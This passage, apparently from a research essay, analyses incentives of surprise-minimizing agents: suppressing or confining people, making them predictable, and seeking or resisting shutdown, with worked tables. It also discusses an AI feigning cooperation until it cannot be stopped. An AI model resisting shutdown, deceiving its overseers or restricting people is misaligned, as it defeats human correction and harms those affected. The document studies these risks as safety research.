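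| Share of time the person is present | Average surprise (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.11 |

The agent now has a strong reason not to remove the person. But it also has a reason to stop the person from leaving because, as in Wentworth's account of optimization, it does best by always producing the model's most probable state. If the agent were rewarded for matching the whole distribution, as in Schwartenbeck and colleagues' objective, it would do best with the person present 90% of the time. Even then, it could reach 90% by deciding when the person comes and goes.

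A model that keeps learning gives weaker protection against removal, because the person's absence would gradually become familiar.

### Does a small weight or limited ability prevent suppression?

If surprise is only a small part of the reward, suppression may not be worth the lost task reward. With 10,000 steps left, suppression saves 620 nats compared with hiding. At a weight of 10⁻⁴, the lower weight in Chen's CoinRun experiments, this is worth 0.06 points. Over a million steps, it would save about 80,000 nats, worth 8 points. So if suppression loses task reward only once, a small weight discourages it only while the horizon is short. A small weight works better if people contribute to the task at every step, because suppression saves only 0.08 nats, or 0.000008 points, per step, and even a tiny regular contribution would outweigh that.

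Adding a surprise term may also have little effect on behaviour. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared real mice with simulated agents in a maze where a robot hunts the mouse and hits it with puffs of air. The agents earned a point for reaching the goal and lost one for a puff. They succeeded about 80% of the time, close to the mice's 86%. But the agents took direct routes, while the mice waited near the entrance and mostly kept to the walls. When a reward based on SMiRL was added, the agents kept largely the same main routes and did not become more cautious.

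This is limited evidence about suppression, because the agents could not disable the predator and because Han and colleagues measured surprise by prediction error instead of unfamiliarity.

An agent's limited ability can also protect people, depending on what happens when suppression fails. Suppose an agent with 10,000 steps left can try to suppress the disturbance and hide if it fails. Failure then results in a total of about 1,220 nats of surprise, and the attempt is worthwhile if it has at least a 24% chance of success. If the agent also loses its hiding place when it fails, the total is 5,200 nats and the chance of success has to be at least 87%. A weak agent may therefore leave people alone only because it would probably fail, so its behavior is poor evidence of what a stronger agent would do.

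### Is being switched off a surprise or perfect quiet?

Some of Berseth and colleagues' agents learned to end their own episodes. In Doom, they died as soon as possible, which returned them to a similar starting state. In Tetris, stacking pieces quickly in one tower kept entropy low and ended the game. The experimenters therefore added god mode and soft resets. The reward favoured shutdown in these cases, but other ways of scoring the end of an episode would make an agent resist shutdown.

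Suppose an agent has 10,000 steps left. If it keeps running, its surprise will be 0.1 nats per step, or 1,000 nats in total. Switching it off makes everything in its state predictable except a power light, which has been on since the start of the episode and would now stay off. The learning model starts with one imaginary observation of the light on and one of it off.

| How the program scores the time after shutdown | Total surprise after shutdown (nats) | The agent has a reason to |
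|---|---|---|
| Scoring stops | 0 | cause shutdown |
| Model keeps learning, after 100 steps of history | 562 | cause shutdown |
| Model keeps learning, after 1,000 steps of history | 3,349 | prevent shutdown |
| Fixed model gives "off" a probability of 0.001 | about 69,000 | prevent shutdown |

The longer the light has been on, the longer the off state takes to become familiar. The same agent could therefore seek shutdown early in an episode and resist it later.

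*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires an agent to shut down when asked and to have no incentive either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. In every row of the table, the agent has one of these incentives. It would have neither only if the totals for shutting down and continuing were equal, and if a designer made them equal, they would become unequal as the history grew.

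A well-known argument that an uncertain agent will accept shutdown doesn't apply to a pure surprise minimizer, because such an agent isn't trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that the argument is about an agent that is trying to satisfy a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that a request to shut down can change an agent's beliefs before it acts, for instance by making it think a catastrophe is more likely if it continues. This would influence a surprise minimizer only to the extent that the catastrophe would lead to unfamiliar states.

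*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a more general argument about agents that treat their goal as settled and see no benefit in being corrected. Such an agent has a reason to make an override less likely, because people's power to override it lowers its expected success. It could remove people, comply with them, make itself indispensable or influence them, depending on the drawbacks of each option for the agent. The argument assumes that being overridden would be a loss for the agent, which is false in the first two rows of the table. Where the assumption holds, the option with the fewest drawbacks for the agent may leave everyone unharmed.

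### Making people predictable instead of removing them

A system that benefits from accurate prediction can improve its predictions or make people more predictable. Suppose a news service has equal numbers of two types of reader, and its program predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for the first type and 60% for the second. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If the second type leaves, accuracy rises to 90% without any improvement in the program.

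Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this in a simulated news service. Showing readers a type of article raised their interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. A simple network predicted which type of article each reader would click. Some runs also used population-based training, which trains many networks at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This method compares networks by their results over a longer period, so it can favour those that have made their own readers easier to predict.

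Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training and changed readers' interests more. The readership usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. At accuracies below 60%, however, population-based training changed readers less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong predictors can exploit this incentive. The simulation was designed to make recommendations change readers, so it shows how training can strengthen the effect but not how large the effect is in real services.

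In the news service, the incentive to change readers was a side effect of how the networks were trained. In SMiRL the incentive is explicit, because the agent is trained to change what happens so that it meets less surprise in the future. A person who follows a fixed routine may cause much less surprise than one who doesn't, and persuading someone to keep to a routine may take less effort than locking them out.

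One possible safeguard is to set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent considers only the next step. This would also remove the reason to build a shelter, and it may not work reliably. Krueger and colleagues tested such agents in a game where cooperating lowers the current reward but raises the next one, so the agents should never cooperate. Yet in three of five Q-learning runs, without any population-based training, they cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agents tended to repeat their last action, so they were often cooperating again when they received the reward for having cooperated one step earlier.

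Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that a different learner would benefit from any change it made. This largely solved the problem in their simplest tests but did not work well in the news service.

### Interfering with what would have happened anyway

A reward meant to prevent harm can also lead an agent to interfere with people. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) wanted to discourage needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal, so they gave the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. But if a person is about to eat some food, future tasks that involve the food will soon become impossible, which gives the agent a reason to take the food away.

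They say an extra reward creates an interference incentive if, without any task reward, some policy earns more of it than a default policy such as doing nothing. By this definition, surprise minimization creates one in every environment where the agent can lower surprise by acting. Berseth and colleagues designed SMiRL for exactly these unstable environments. The definition also covers dodging a fireball or closing a window, so an interference incentive need not be a reason to harm anyone.

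Krakovna and colleagues removed the incentive from their own reward by comparing the agent's results with those of doing nothing. The agent gets full credit for a future task if it can complete the task at least as quickly as it could have after doing nothing. They tested this in a small sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a customer. Without the comparison, the agent took a longer route to its goal in every episode to push the dish off the belt. Adding the comparison stopped this entirely. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the comparison reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

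A designer could apply the same idea to surprise by penalizing only the surprise that exceeds what the agent would have experienced by doing nothing. In the earlier example, tolerating the person would have no penalty, while hiding and suppressing would still have their initial penalties, so the agent would leave the person alone. But it would also have no reason to dodge fireballs or clear rows in Tetris, so the change would remove most of what makes surprise minimization useful.

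Chance events cause a further problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who enters a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person would knock the vase over, and should not break it otherwise. To tell these cases apart, the agent would have to know what would have happened this time if it had done nothing. A simulation can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this in the real world. This is a serious limitation because surprise minimization is most useful where chance events are common.

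Krakovna and colleagues expect that an agent maximizing empowerment instead of minimizing surprise would also interfere, because other people's actions can reduce the number of states it can reliably reach.

### Is removing uncertainty the same as gaining power?

In *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, Hallgren (2023) argues that an agent gains power by reducing the unpredictability of everything outside its control. In a chess game between Alice and Bob, for example, each of Bob's choices that Alice can't predict doubles the number of positions she has to allow for. She can reduce that number by limiting Bob's influence or by learning to predict him. Hallgren treats the agent's influence and its environment's influence as summing to one, so Alice gains whatever influence Bob loses.

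Alice can reduce her uncertainty by reading Bob's mind or by limiting his influence, and the two have different effects on her power. If Bob can win whatever Alice does, reading his mind removes her uncertainty without improving her position. Limiting his influence may not help her either, if it freezes her own pieces along with his. Turner and colleagues prove their power-seeking results for fully observable Markov decision processes, where the uncertainty is about which goal the agent has, although Hallgren says that power-seeking does not arise in that setting.

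Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, also connect reducing uncertainty with seeking power in a highly idealized agent. But their argument relies on empowerment too, so it gives little reason to expect power-seeking from an agent that only minimizes surprise.

One commenter on Hallgren's post pointed out that an agent needs energy to keep its surroundings orderly, which limits how much it can control. But the surprise reward does not itself penalize energy use, so an agent would have a reason to save energy only if running short led to surprising states.

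The same commenter argued that intelligent agents who meet repeatedly, and can all gain from working together, do best by being honest and cooperating. Hallgren replied that competition for energy is zero-sum over a long enough period, so a capable AI could pretend to cooperate until people could no longer stop it. Hallgren's argument becomes the stronger one if the agent stops depending on people. In the cost example, too, the agent cooperates only while that is the easiest way to avoid surprise.

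The commenter also gave domestication as an example of species benefiting from each other, and noted that domesticated mammals now outweigh wild ones by about ten to one. But people fence these animals in and breed them to be docile. A surprise minimizer could have a similar reason to keep people alive while restricting what they do.
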